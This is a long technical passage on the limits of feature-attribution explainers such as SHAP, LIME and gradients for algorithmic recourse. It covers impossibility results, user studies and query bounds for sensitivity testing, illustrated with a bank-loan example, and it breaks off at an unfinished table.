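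Haufe and colleagues call features like $X_2$ suppressor variables, and report that the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give them nonzero scores. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. An auditor who finds a large score for age then has to decide whether this correction counts as relying on age. Haufe and colleagues take such cases to show that current explainers cannot serve most of the purposes people have for them. That seems right for scientific discovery, but the applicant only wants the bank's model to output 5. An explainer can be right about how to get that output even if the payment does not improve her real chance of repaying.

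### The gradient and small changes

Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee for the gradient covers one narrow question about the model, whether a small change in feature $j$ can noticeably change the output. The user picks a radius $\delta$ and a slope $\varepsilon$ that she considers noticeable. The null hypothesis is that no move of feature $j$ by up to $\delta$ changes the output by more than $\delta\varepsilon/2$, and the alternative is that some such move changes it by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. They state in Proposition 3.5 that, for a small enough $\delta$, a test based on the gradient has specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1.

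The proof uses the fact that a differentiable function is approximately linear near the input, so its slope there approximately determines how much its output changes. But how near the input must be depends on the model. The published proof takes $\delta$ from the differentiability of a single model, whereas the proposition needs one $\delta$ that works for the whole class. If the class contains every function with a gradient at the input, no such $\delta$ exists. For any radius the user picks, the class contains two models with gradient zero at the input, one that is constant and another that is flat for the first quarter of the radius and then climbs steeply.

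A limit on how fast slopes can change repairs this. Let $s$ be the gradient's entry for feature $j$, and suppose the slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of movement. Then for every move $\alpha$ of size at most $\delta$,

$$\bigl|f(x + \alpha e_j) - f(x) - \alpha s\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\delta^2 ,$$

where $e_j$ is a unit step in feature $j$. Under the null hypothesis this gives $|s| \le \varepsilon/2 + \beta\delta/2$, and under the alternative it gives $|s| > \varepsilon - \beta\delta/2$. If $\delta \le \varepsilon/(2\beta)$, the null keeps $|s|$ at or below $3\varepsilon/4$ and the alternative pushes it above. A user who rejects the null hypothesis exactly when $|s| > 3\varepsilon/4$ is then right about every model in the class.

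Proposition 3.6 is the corresponding negative result. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no complete and linear explainer can beat guessing on the same question. But the proposition requires a model class that contains every piecewise linear function with a gradient at the input, including the flat-then-steep model on which the gradient also fails. As published, the two propositions therefore don't compare the explainers on equal terms.

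The contrast also holds in a fairer comparison, between two smooth, simple models of a single feature. The baseline is uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and the input is 0.5. One model is constant at 0, and the other is $f(t) = 0.2t + 1.2t^2$. The second model outputs 0.4 at the input and averages 0.4 over the baseline, so every complete explainer, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, gives the feature a score of 0 in both models. Their scores therefore cannot distinguish the models at any radius. The gradients at the input are 0 and 1.4. The slope of the second model changes at a rate of 2.4, so with $\varepsilon = 0.7$ the gradient test is reliable for any radius up to about 0.146.

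However, the gradient test depends on knowing $\beta$. Günther and colleagues require the same kind of limit before they call the gradient informative, and add that limiting the size of the slopes is not enough. They describe functions that are almost straight at a large scale but covered in tiny, steep wiggles. One such function, $t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$, stays within 0.01 of a straight line with slope 1, but its gradient is 11 at $t = 0$ and −9 at $t = 0.00314$. With $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.000035, which is too small to help anyone with a debt.

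A bank could give its applicants the missing number by providing the regional guarantee that Günther and colleagues propose, which consists of a radius and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within that radius. With the gradient and these two numbers, an applicant could work out which payments the advice covers.

### Explainers as local approximations

For payments outside that range she needs an explainer that covers larger changes. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, provide a way of comparing the candidates. They show that eight common explainers all fit a simple model $g$ to the complicated model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

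$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models, $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of those changes, and $\ell$ penalises a bad fit. The explainers differ in the changes they use and in whether $g$ must match the model's outputs or its slopes.

| Explainer | Changes to the input | What $g$ has to match |
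|---|---|---|
| Gradient | added noise, shrinking to nothing | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | added normal noise | slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | added normal noise | outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | the whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | the same, with the factor close to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | random features switched off, exponential weights | outputs |
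| Kernel SHAP | random features switched off, Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | outputs |

From this common form, Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any model in $\mathcal{G}$ achieves. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error reaches at least $d$. This is because the explanation is itself a member of $\mathcal{G}$, so it must err by at least $d$ on some input, and its error reaches at least $d$ in any neighbourhood containing that input.

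For the model $f(t) = t - 4t^3$ on $[-1, 1]$, the straight line with the smallest worst-case error is $-2t$. Its largest error is 1, so every linear explanation of this model is off by at least 1 somewhere. The gradient at zero gives the line $g(t) = t$, which is off by 4 at $t = 1$. The line $-2t$ slopes downwards, although the model rises at zero.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests because it only guarantees a failure somewhere, possibly at inputs the user will never care about. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their result, by contrast, places the failure in the region of interest. Still, the theorem rules out looking for the best explainer without first naming a neighbourhood.

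Han and colleagues propose a check called model recovery to help users choose. If the complicated model is linear, the explanation should return that model. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the linear model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the applicant's debt under the original straight term, the first three return −1.5 and the other five return −3. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the added-noise methods for continuous features and the switching-off methods for yes-or-no features. None of the eight methods passes the check for features with several discrete values.

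There is a good independent reason for part of this advice. If the model is a sine wave and the input is a whole number of half-waves from zero, setting the feature to zero doesn't change the output, so an explainer that does this misses all the variation in between. But the check favors explainers that measure the effect of one more step of debt, so model recovery helps users who have already decided to ask about slopes. For someone who wants to compare the applicant with a person of average debt, −3 is the right answer.

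The same dependence affects benchmarks. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on World Health Organization life-expectancy data and used each explainer to identify the least important features at 100 test points. They then changed those features and measured how much the output changed, with smaller changes counting as better. When they replaced the features with zeros, the explainers that scale inputs or switch features off did best. When they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that blurs or masks parts of an image, like those in the studies of combined explainers, similarly favours explainers whose own comparisons resemble blurring or masking.

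### Measuring the errors on the task itself

The remedy is to test explainers on the question the user will ask. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, do this cheaply with a simulated user, a second machine-learning model. They generate many cases with known answers, train the simulated user on exactly the information a person would have (the input, perhaps the prediction, and the explanation), and measure its accuracy on new cases. If the simulated user cannot learn to answer from a given explanation, there is little reason to expect people to.

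One of Chen and colleagues' tasks, which is close to recourse, is to tell whether the model's output rises when a particular feature increases. They varied the dataset and the model from case to case so that the simulated user could not just memorise one model's behaviour. Another task is to tell whether the training data contained a particular mistake. In the corrupted datasets, 10% of the people earning over $50,000 had their age replaced by the average, 38. Chen and colleagues also ran both tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with 20 people for each kind of information. Each person practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 without.

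| Information shown | Does the output rise? Simulated user | Does the output rise? People | Data mistake? Simulated user | Data mistake? People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| Additive model's scores | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

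LIME was the only useful explainer for the direction of a change, while SHAP and the additive model were the useful ones for the data mistake. Any general ranking of the explainers would have been wrong for one of the two tasks.

SHAP's success on the data mistake doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the question was about the training data rather than the model's behaviour near one input. People also saw scatter plots of scores for 1,000 rows instead of a single list. With one row per case, the simulated user reached only 63.2%.

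SHAP may have misled people about direction, since the interval around 41.4% lies wholly below one half and a person who reads a positive score as "more is better" will often be wrong. But the people who had no explanation in the other task did just as badly, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between SHAP and no explanation on direction. With 20 people in each group, only the large gaps are informative.

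The known answers for the simulation come from running the model. To find out whether the output rises, someone has to raise the feature and run the model, and anyone who can do that does not need LIME for the same input. The simulation is still worthwhile if the explanation will go to people who cannot run the model, as long as they face models similar to the ones in the test. It is more useful for questions like the one about the data mistake, which no one can answer by running the model once.

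*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applies simulated users to an earlier experiment in which professional analysts reviewed transactions for fraud. The simulated users received each transaction, the model's estimate of fraud, and either no explanation or one from LIME, TreeSHAP or a third method. They trained on 1,000 transactions and were tested on 500 more. The original experiment avoided showing an analyst the same transaction twice, so each explainer was paired with different transactions. A difference in results between two explainers could therefore partly reflect which transactions were easier.

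### People with and without attributions

Chen and colleagues warn that a simulated user's accuracy measures the information in an explanation, not what people will learn from it. With LIME, the simulated user was almost perfect on direction, but people were right about 69% of the time. People can also do better with an explanation that contains no information about the model.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether a text was deceptive. Some saw words highlighted by LIME, some saw similar examples, and some saw words highlighted at random. All three groups reliably did better than people without explanations. Because random highlights also helped, the improvement in the LIME group can't all be credited to LIME's choice of words. The paper also notes that people were poor at spotting deception on their own, which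 left plenty of room for improvement. It recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they lack.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments on a different task, in which 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk learned to predict an image classifier's decisions, some of them with explanations during training. Those given uninformative explanations did worse than those given none. The difference between the tasks probably matters, because someone judging a text can ignore a bad highlight and read on, while someone trying to predict a classifier from false clues learns the wrong thing about it.

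The most common test of understanding is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. Two studies from 2026 use it. *CoAX* (2026) reports on 335 participants who predicted an AI's labels after seeing importance scores, attributions or neither. In each of two sessions, they had 10 practice trials and then 36 test trials, half with the explanation in view and half without. Comparing the two halves helps separate what people read off the scores from what they learned about the model. Another 165 people failed the comprehension questions and didn't take part, so the results cover only the two thirds who could read the display.

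*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests whether explanations that score higher on technical measures of correctness also give people a better understanding, which is an assumption behind most technical benchmarks. Participants predict a model's output on synthetic time series, while the experimenters vary how correct the attributions are.

Forward simulation has a weakness as a test of attributions, though. If the explainer is complete, a person who knows the baseline average can add the scores to it and get the prediction. The applicant could predict her refusal this way and still not know whether to raise or lower her debt. Completeness makes forward simulation easy and is part of the reason recourse from SHAP scores is impossible, so predicting outputs correctly is poor evidence that people can use an explanation to decide what to change.

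### Users who don't yet have a question

Many people use an explainer because they don't know what to ask. An engineer with a new model may want to see whether anything looks odd, and requiring her to state a precise hypothesis doesn't help her. Chen and colleagues took their data-mistake task from a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists freely explored models using SHAP and additive models. Four of the 11 users mentioned the missing-value problem and three mentioned redundant features, without being told which mistakes to look for.

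The engineer can use attributions as leads here, provided she turns each one into a question and tests it. A false lead wastes one check. A missed lead is more serious, because the model may respond strongly to a feature with a score of zero, and she would have no reason to check it. So she can find problems by exploring with SHAP, but if she finds none, she can't conclude that the model has none.

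An explanation can also mislead when the reader has a different question from the one it was made to answer. A bank might compute SHAP scores to compare an applicant with its average customer, then print "debt: −3" on her refusal letter. She will read it as advice. The instructions in Chen and colleagues' experiment called the scores "importance scores", which left the comparison unexplained. The bank could instead write, "With average debt and everything else unchanged, your score would have been 3 points higher."

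### Who sets the radius, the threshold and the distribution

A precise question has settings, and they can decide the answer. Consider $f(t) = t - 4t^3$ again, at the input $t = 0$. The version of recourse that Bilodeau and colleagues formalise compares the average output over increases up to some radius with the average over decreases. Since this function is symmetric, with $f(-t) = -f(t)$, it is enough to look at the increases. If all changes up to the radius $r$ are equally likely, their average output is

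$$\frac{1}{r}\int_0^r (t - 4t^3)\,dt = \frac{r}{2} - r^3 ,$$

which is positive for $r$ below about 0.71 and negative above it.

| Radius | Average output over increases | Slope of the best-fitting line | Average slope | Output after the full increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.084 | 0.14 | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −3 | −3 |

The correct recourse is to increase the feature when changes are limited to 0.5, but to decrease it when changes of up to 1 are allowed. Han and colleagues recommend fixing the neighbourhood, but that isn't enough to determine the direction either. At a radius of 0.6, the table's columns still differ. A line fitted to the model's outputs slopes up, while one fitted to the model's slopes goes down over the same inputs.

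The distribution of changes also matters. If the radius stays at 1 but a change of size $t$ has density $3(1-t)^2$, small changes are much more likely than large ones. The average output over increases is then $0.25 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.05$, and the advice switches back to increasing the feature.

For the spurious-feature test, someone also has to decide how large an effect counts. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues set the cutoff at the 80th percentile of the variation they measured when changing features in the same dataset. This is a sensible way to compare explainers, but it counts roughly a fifth of the features as sensitive, however much or little the network responds to them. An auditor needs an absolute threshold, and even a small effect may matter a great deal. A bank could call a 0.05 change in score from changing the postcode negligible, even though it decides whether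 an applicant at 4.98 gets a loan.

So whoever writes the question has some control over the answer. A bank that wants to look helpful could pick a radius at which its advice sounds encouraging, and one that wants to look fair could raise the threshold until postcode's influence falls below it. Once the task is stated, part of the difficulty lies in choosing these settings rather than in the explainer, and no theorem determines the right values. The applicant is the best judge of how much debt she can pay off, and a regulator has a better claim than the bank to decide how much influence a postcode may have.

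The older methods have settings too, but users mostly accept the default for SHAP's baseline or LIME's $\sigma$ without learning that they have chosen anything. If the bank instead states its setting as "within half a step, all changes equally likely", the applicant can object that she cannot manage half a step, and an auditor with access to the model can repeat the calculation with a different radius. Better still, the bank can report the range over which its answer holds, which for the cubic would be "increase, for any radius up to 0.7". Bilodeau and colleagues similarly report that their results changed little as they varied the radius from 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

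## When the stated task is itself impossible: recourse with stable scores

An applicant who has settled her question, including how far she can move, might also reasonably ask that the bank give nearly the same advice to applicants with nearly the same finances. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution method can both always point users towards a successful change and vary continuously with their data. Their result covers every attribution method, even one that uses full knowledge of the model, whereas the guessing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear explainers.

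### Two demands on one score

The user starts at $x$ and can move to any point $y$ within a distance $\delta$ that also meets her constraints $C(x)$. She cannot lower her age, for instance. A utility $u_f(x,y)$ measures what the move is worth to her, and she is satisfied if it reaches a threshold $\tau$. For a refused applicant, the utility can simply be the model's output at $y$, and $\tau$ the score that the bank requires. The successful points within her reach are

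$$T(x) = \{\,y : \lVert x - y\rVert \le \delta,\; y \in C(x),\; u_f(x,y) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method $\varphi_f$ recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\varphi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

The scores form an arrow that must point toward a successful point. It can point toward any such point and have any length above zero. If the user has no successful point within reach, the arrow can be anything.

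They call the method robust if $\varphi_f$ is a continuous function of $x$, so that its scores never jump. Researchers often also require a limit on how fast the scores change, but a method that isn't continuous can't meet that requirement either.

One example is a model with a single feature $x$ that accepts anyone with $|x| \ge 1$, where users can change $x$ by at most 1. A refused user with $x < 0$, such as one at −0.2, can reach −1 but not 1, so her score must be negative. Similarly, the score must be positive for a refused user with $x > 0$. A continuous score must therefore be 0 at $x = 0$, which gives a user there no direction to move, even though she can reach both −1 and 1.

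Stating the task more precisely would not help, because the example already fixes the model, the threshold and the reach. Naming a task removes ambiguity about what the user is asking, but it can't reconcile the demands for recourse and stability. Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability, because such an explanation is meant to provide recourse. Caraker and colleagues offer ties as an answer to instability across retrained models, but ties don't help here because a zero gives the user no direction.

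The two demands conflict only when a user's reach, the distance she can move, is at least 1 and less than 2. If the reach is below 1, users near 0 have no recourse, so their scores can pass through zero without breaking any rule. If it is at least 2, every refused user can get to 1, and "increase" is correct advice for all of them.

By the general theorem, for any positive reach and any utility that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move, some continuous model produces this conflict. The other conditions are mild. Some change in output must bring a large enough gain to a user who is not already satisfied, and the inputs must include a line segment longer than her reach. Adding features does not avoid the conflict, because the model in the proof uses only one feature, and the arrow must still reverse along it.

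In the example, the continuous score $\varphi(x) = x$ points the right way for every refused user except the one at exactly 0, but its size can mislead. A user at 0.01 gets a score of 0.01 although she has to move 0.99, while a user at 0.9 gets 0.9 and has to move only 0.1. Someone who ignores small scores would therefore miss the advice that calls for the largest change. Other continuous scores have a similar problem. If a score changes by at most $K$ per unit of $x$, it cannot exceed $K|x|$, so it must be weak near the point where the advice reverses.

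### How common methods fail

SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must sometimes fail to provide recourse. Fokkema and colleagues take the model $f(x) = x^2$ and a user who wants to raise the output by $\tau$. The noise averages out, so SmoothGrad's score is the plain slope, $2x$. This score has the right sign everywhere except at $x = 0$, where it is zero even though the user could succeed by moving $\sqrt{\tau}$ in either direction.

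Integrated Gradients fails for many more users. Suppose the model is $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, the baseline is 0, and a user with a reach of 1 wants to halve the output. Her score is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. At 1.5 it is −0.89, so the arrow points left. But moving one step left multiplies the output by about 7, while moving one step right divides it by about 55. The arrow points the wrong way for every user beyond 1. Reversing the sign convention would correct these arrows but make the arrow wrong for a user at −1.5, who gets the same score and needs to go left. With one feature and this baseline, every complete explainer returns these scores, including SHAP.

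Fokkema and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP on a small set of profile pictures, an example inspired by van Erven's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their model accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. It has the same form as the earlier one-feature example, with contrast as the feature.

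In one rejected picture, the person and the background were equally bright on average. Darkening the background would have got the picture accepted. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME with automatic segments gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME with the person and the background as its two segments gave every pixel a large positive score, and SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative one. Following either set of scores would brighten or darken the whole picture and leave the contrast unchanged. For another rejected picture, the gradient methods and LIME with automatic segments did provide recourse. These two examples show how the failure happens, but they are too few to estimate how often it does.

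The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar input that would get the result the user wants. The difference between that input and the user's own is an attribution. If the counterfactual is the nearest successful point, this attribution always provides recourse when recourse exists, so it must sometimes be unstable. In the one-feature example, the nearest accepted point is 0.99 to the left for a user at −0.01 and 0.99 to the right for a user at 0.01. Their attributions therefore differ by 1.98, although their inputs differ by only 0.02.

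### Models that allow both

Some models avoid the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual varies continuously if users can change every feature freely and the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. Each refused user then has exactly one nearest accepted point.

The bank's original model qualifies. It outputs 5 or more exactly when twice the income and twice the savings are both at least 1.5 times the debt, and two such linear conditions define a convex set. The refused applicant has income 1, savings 3 and debt 2. The nearest accepted point is (1.32, 3, 1.76), so the advice is to raise her income by 0.32 and pay off 0.24 of her debt. For otherwise identical applicants with lower savings, the advice changes gradually. With savings of 1, it is to raise income and savings by 0.24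 each and pay off 0.35 of the debt. By contrast, the gradient's whole score for income shifts suddenly to savings once savings fall below income.

The jagged debt term can destroy this stability. Suppose this term keeps rising at the same rate above a debt of 2, and applicants can change only their debt. With this applicant's income and savings, the bank lends if the debt is at most 0.86 or at least 3. The smallest change that gets the loan is to pay off 1.04 steps at a debt of 1.9, but to borrow one more step at a debt of 2.

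Under fairly weak conditions, the nearest counterfactual jumps only at inputs where two or more successful points are equally near. For a refused user who wants a particular class, these inputs have zero total volume. Fokkema and colleagues rightly do not accept zero volume as a solution, because everyone close to such an input has a neighbour who gets very different advice.

The conflict can get worse if users may change only one feature at a time. Consider a two-feature model that accepts everyone on or outside the unit circle, and users with a reach of 0.5. If they can move in any direction, the attribution $\varphi(x) = x$ meets both demands. It points every refused user outwards except at the centre, where it is zero but no user can reach the circle. With single-feature changes, a user at (0.6, 0) can succeed only by raising the first feature, and a user at (0, 0.6) only by raising the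 second. Every user on the path from one to the other through (0.6, 0.6) also has recourse. The attribution has to switch features somewhere along this path, and it can't do so continuously without passing through zero.

Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for single-feature changes. A method can meet both demands if and only if we can assign each user who has recourse either a direction that works or, if she is already satisfied, no change, so that groups with different assignments never touch.

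### Returning several options

Fokkema and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary idea, that a method could return the set of all directions that work instead of just one. Stability would then mean that the set varies continuously. This is not enough in the one-feature example, where a user at −0.01 gets "left", a user at 0 gets "left or right", and a user at 0.01 gets "right".

This works better when users can move farther. If they can move by 1.5, everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 gets both directions. The set still jumps at ±0.5, where one direction drops out, but two users less than 1 apart always share a direction. The bank could remove this jump by listing both exits with their distances, whether or not they are within reach: "move left by $1 + x$ or right by $1 - x$". These distances change smoothly, and the user can apply her own limit on how far she can move.

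However, picking one working direction for every user makes the attribution unstable. The result is a single recourse-sensitive attribution, which must jump somewhere under the theorem, whether the bank, its software or the applicant picks. If the reach is 1.5, a lottery can soften the jump, because the probability of "right" can rise gradually from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at 0.5. But then two identical applicants may receive opposite advice.

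The choice also gives power to whoever makes it. With the extended debt term and a reach of 1.2, our applicant could get the loan by paying off 1.14 steps or borrowing one more. A bank that profits from lending might show her only the second option. Researchers now study this kind of cherry-picking, as in *On the definition and detection of cherry-picking in counterfactual explanations* (2026). *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) points out that counterfactual methods must select from many scenarios, which can give conflicting reasons for the same decision. Some scenarios are impossible in practice, such as gaining weight while lowering one's body mass index.

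Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, analyse an idealised explainer that returns every counterfactual whose distance is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the nearest one's. The list is still not fully stable, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can remove counterfactuals at the edge of the tolerance. But a user's nearest counterfactual is also on the list of anyone who has the same prediction and is less than $\epsilon/2$ away. Suppose two such users are a distance $r < \epsilon/2$ apart. The first user's nearest counterfactual is at most $r$ further from the second user than from the first, and the second user's own nearest counterfactual is at most $r$ closer to the second user than the first user's is to the first. The two counterfactuals' distances from the second user therefore differ by at most $2r$, which is below $\epsilon$.

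Such a list can be infinitely long, so Leofante and Potyka built a practical version. It starts from nearby training examples with the desired prediction, keeps those that lie in different directions, and moves each as close to the user as possible. They allowed at most five options per user and compared the method with DiCE, a standard program for generating diverse counterfactuals. They then added a little random noise to each input, ran both methods again and measured how far the lists had moved. The last column below divides the largest shift by the average distance.

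| Dataset | Method | Average distance to the options | Largest shift within the list | Shift relative to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Leofante and Potyka | 0.52 | 0.24 | 46% |
| Diabetes | DiCE | 1.06 | 0.38 | 36% |
| NO2 | Leofante and Potyka | 0.31 | 0.16 | 52% |
| NO2 | DiCE | 0.80 | 0.26 | 33% |
| News | Leofante and Potyka | 0.75 | 0.52 | 69% |
| News | DiCE | 1.47 | 0.94 | 64% |

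The new method's lists moved less than DiCE's on all three datasets, and Leofante and Potyka conclude that it is more robust. But its options were also much closer to the user, which is valuable in itself and leaves them less room to move. Relative to that distance, its largest shifts were bigger than DiCE's on all three datasets, while its average shifts were about the same on Diabetes and NO2 and smaller on News. The evidence that it gives steadier advice is therefore weaker than it appears from the raw shifts. The new method is also faster, taking at most 0.3 seconds where DiCE took more than a minute.

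### Changing what the score describes

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest explaining the decision in terms of a more abstract feature, such as contrast for the profile pictures. "Increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected picture for which a fix is within reach, so the wording never has to change. If the person and the background are equally bright, the user can make either one darker. This only works if someone finds a feature in which the model is simple and that users know how to change. A bank whose model combines hundreds of features may not have one.

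A score can also leave out the direction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes scoring each feature by the probability that a person can get the desired outcome by changing it. In the one-feature example with a reach of 1.5, suppose all reachable values are equally likely. The feature then scores one third for a user at 0, because a third of the values she can reach are at or beyond ±1. This score varies continuously and is not zero at 0. She can learn from it that changing the feature could help, but not which way to change it.

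### Other kinds of stability

Applicants may also want advice that holds up when the bank is unsure which features cause which. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes a separate impossibility that arises when the data show that two features are related but not which one causes the other. Suppose the model uses only savings, and an applicant can change only her income. If income affects savings, earning more may get her the loan. If savings affect income instead, through interest for example, earning more won't change her savings. No action is then guaranteed to work under both causal graphs, even if some action would work under the true one.

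Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that if many applicants act on their recommendations, the data change, and the bank's next model may have different requirements. An applicant who spends a year paying off debt could then meet the old requirements and still be refused. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, conclude that recourse as currently conceived is not reliably beneficial, because providing it can do harm across the whole system. More immediately, an applicant who is told what would change the present model's decision also needs to know how long the bank will keep that model or honour the advice.

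## Asking the model directly, and what it costs

Suppose the refused applicant could try out the bank's model herself. Under the jagged debt term, she enters her own data four times, with payments of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1.2 steps of debt. The model returns 3.9, 3.5, 4.67 and 5.13, so only the largest of these payments would get her the loan.

Each of these runs is a query, one evaluation of the model on an input the user chooses. A question about one feature usually takes very few queries, but the number can become enormous when many features may change together. The guarantee then also depends on knowing how fast the model's output can change.

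### A test that keeps the outputs

The spurious-feature test extends easily to a group of features, such as the pixels of a watermark or the columns that record where an applicant lives. The user proceeds as follows:

1. She picks the features that should not matter and a range for each. The allowed combinations form a region around the input.
2. She draws $n$ random inputs from this region, leaving all other features as they are.
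3. She runs the model on each and compares the result with the output at the original input.
4. If any output differs, she concludes that the model is sensitive to these features. Otherwise she concludes that it is not.

Theorem 3.3 of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns tests whose only evidence is an attribution, so it does not limit this procedure. The user keeps $n$ separate outputs, all from the region she asked about. For example, the three one-feature models share a SHAP score of 1, but raising the feature from 0 to 0.1 gives an output of 0.1 for the rising model, −0.1 for the falling one and 0 for the constant one.

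SHAP also runs the model many times, but it reports only an average. In that example, about half of its runs fall inside the window, and a user who kept those outputs could tell the three models apart. But the window is often much narrower than the baseline, and then few of SHAP's runs would be relevant even if the user kept them all.

If the features have no effect, every output is the same and the test always gives the right answer, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is harder to guarantee, because the output could change only in a narrow spike between the sampled inputs. Similarly, *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) points out that without assumptions about a function, its value could be arbitrarily lower somewhere that a search for its minimum hasn't sampled.

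### The number of queries

Theorem 5.1 in the paper by Bilodeau and colleagues establishes that enough queries beat guessing, and Theorem D.1 in its appendix gives a number. The assumption that rules out narrow spikes is a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change, known as a Lipschitz constant:

$$|f(y) - f(z)| \le L \max_j |y_j - z_j| .$$

Let $p$ be the number of features that may change, $r$ the width of each feature's range, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest change in output that the user cares about. Suppose the model is sensitive, so that at some point $z^*$ in the region the output differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. At any point where every feature is within $\varepsilon/L$ of its value at $z^*$, the output is within $\varepsilon$ of its value at $z^*$. It therefore still differs from the original, so querying the model at any such point would reveal the sensitivity.

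These points fill a cube of width $2\varepsilon/L$. If the whole cube lies within the region, a random query lands in it with probability

$$q = \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{Lr}\right)^p .$$

All $n$ queries miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the sensitivity is at least $1 - (1-q)^n$. To reach a sensitivity of $s$, the user needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-s)}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{1}{q}\ln\frac{1}{1-s} .$$

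The example in the paper has $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a noticeable change of 0.01, so the chance of a hit is $0.4^p$. For a sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives 5 queries for one feature, about 22,000 for ten and about 210 million for twenty. The paper gives the figure for ten features as roughly 20,000.

The main text describes a slightly different test, which reports sensitivity only if some output changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The derivation does not work for that version. Suppose the largest change is 0.0101. The change may then exceed $\varepsilon$ only on a strip 0.0002 wide, and testing a single feature would take 575 queries instead of 5. The test in the appendix counts any change, as the proof requires.

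If any change counts, a model is sensitive even when its output moves by only a millionth. A user who wants to tolerate changes of up to 0.005 can set the threshold there and still catch every model whose output changes by more than 0.01 somewhere. But this halves the width of the cube that her queries have to hit, so ten features take about 22 million queries instead of 22,000.

The count also depends on the measure of distance, which in the formula is the largest change in any single feature. If the limit $L = 1$ holds for ordinary straight-line distance instead, the cube shrinks to the ball inside it. In ten dimensions that ball fills only 0.25% of the cube, so the number of queries rises from 22,000 to about 8.8 million.

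### When the output changes only in a corner

The factor of 2 in the formula assumes that the cube around $z^*$ lies entirely within the region. If $z^*$ is in a corner, only half of the cube's width is inside in each feature, and the chance of a hit falls to

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{Lr}\right)^p .$$

For ten features this is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. The user then needs about 22 million queries for 90% sensitivity. This figure is not in the paper and comes from repeating the calculation for a corner. If she stopped at 20,000 queries, she would detect the change about 0.2% of the time. Some models that satisfy the assumption respond only in a corner, so the published figure is too low to be a guarantee. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) uses a bound without the factor of 2 when it analyses random search.

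A standard ReLU unit in a neural network can confine its response to a corner, for example by averaging ten features and becoming active only when the average is near the top of its range. With the same $L$ and a largest output of 0.01, such a unit is active in about 0.03% of the region, and 8,200 random queries would find it with 90% probability. So 20,000 queries may be enough for many realistic models, although they do not guarantee the stated sensitivity.

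A regular grid does much better than random sampling in the worst case. *High Dimensional Optimization* gives the number of points for a search over a cube, which in the present notation is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{Lr}{2\varepsilon}\right\rfloor + 1\right)^p .$$

In the example, this means querying three values per feature, each in the middle of one third of the 0.05 range. Every point is then within 0.0084 of a queried value in each feature, so a change above 0.01 must show up in at least one output, even if it comes from a corner.

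| Features changed together | Random queries, 90% sensitivity, away from edges | Random queries, 90% sensitivity, in a corner | Grid, certain to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
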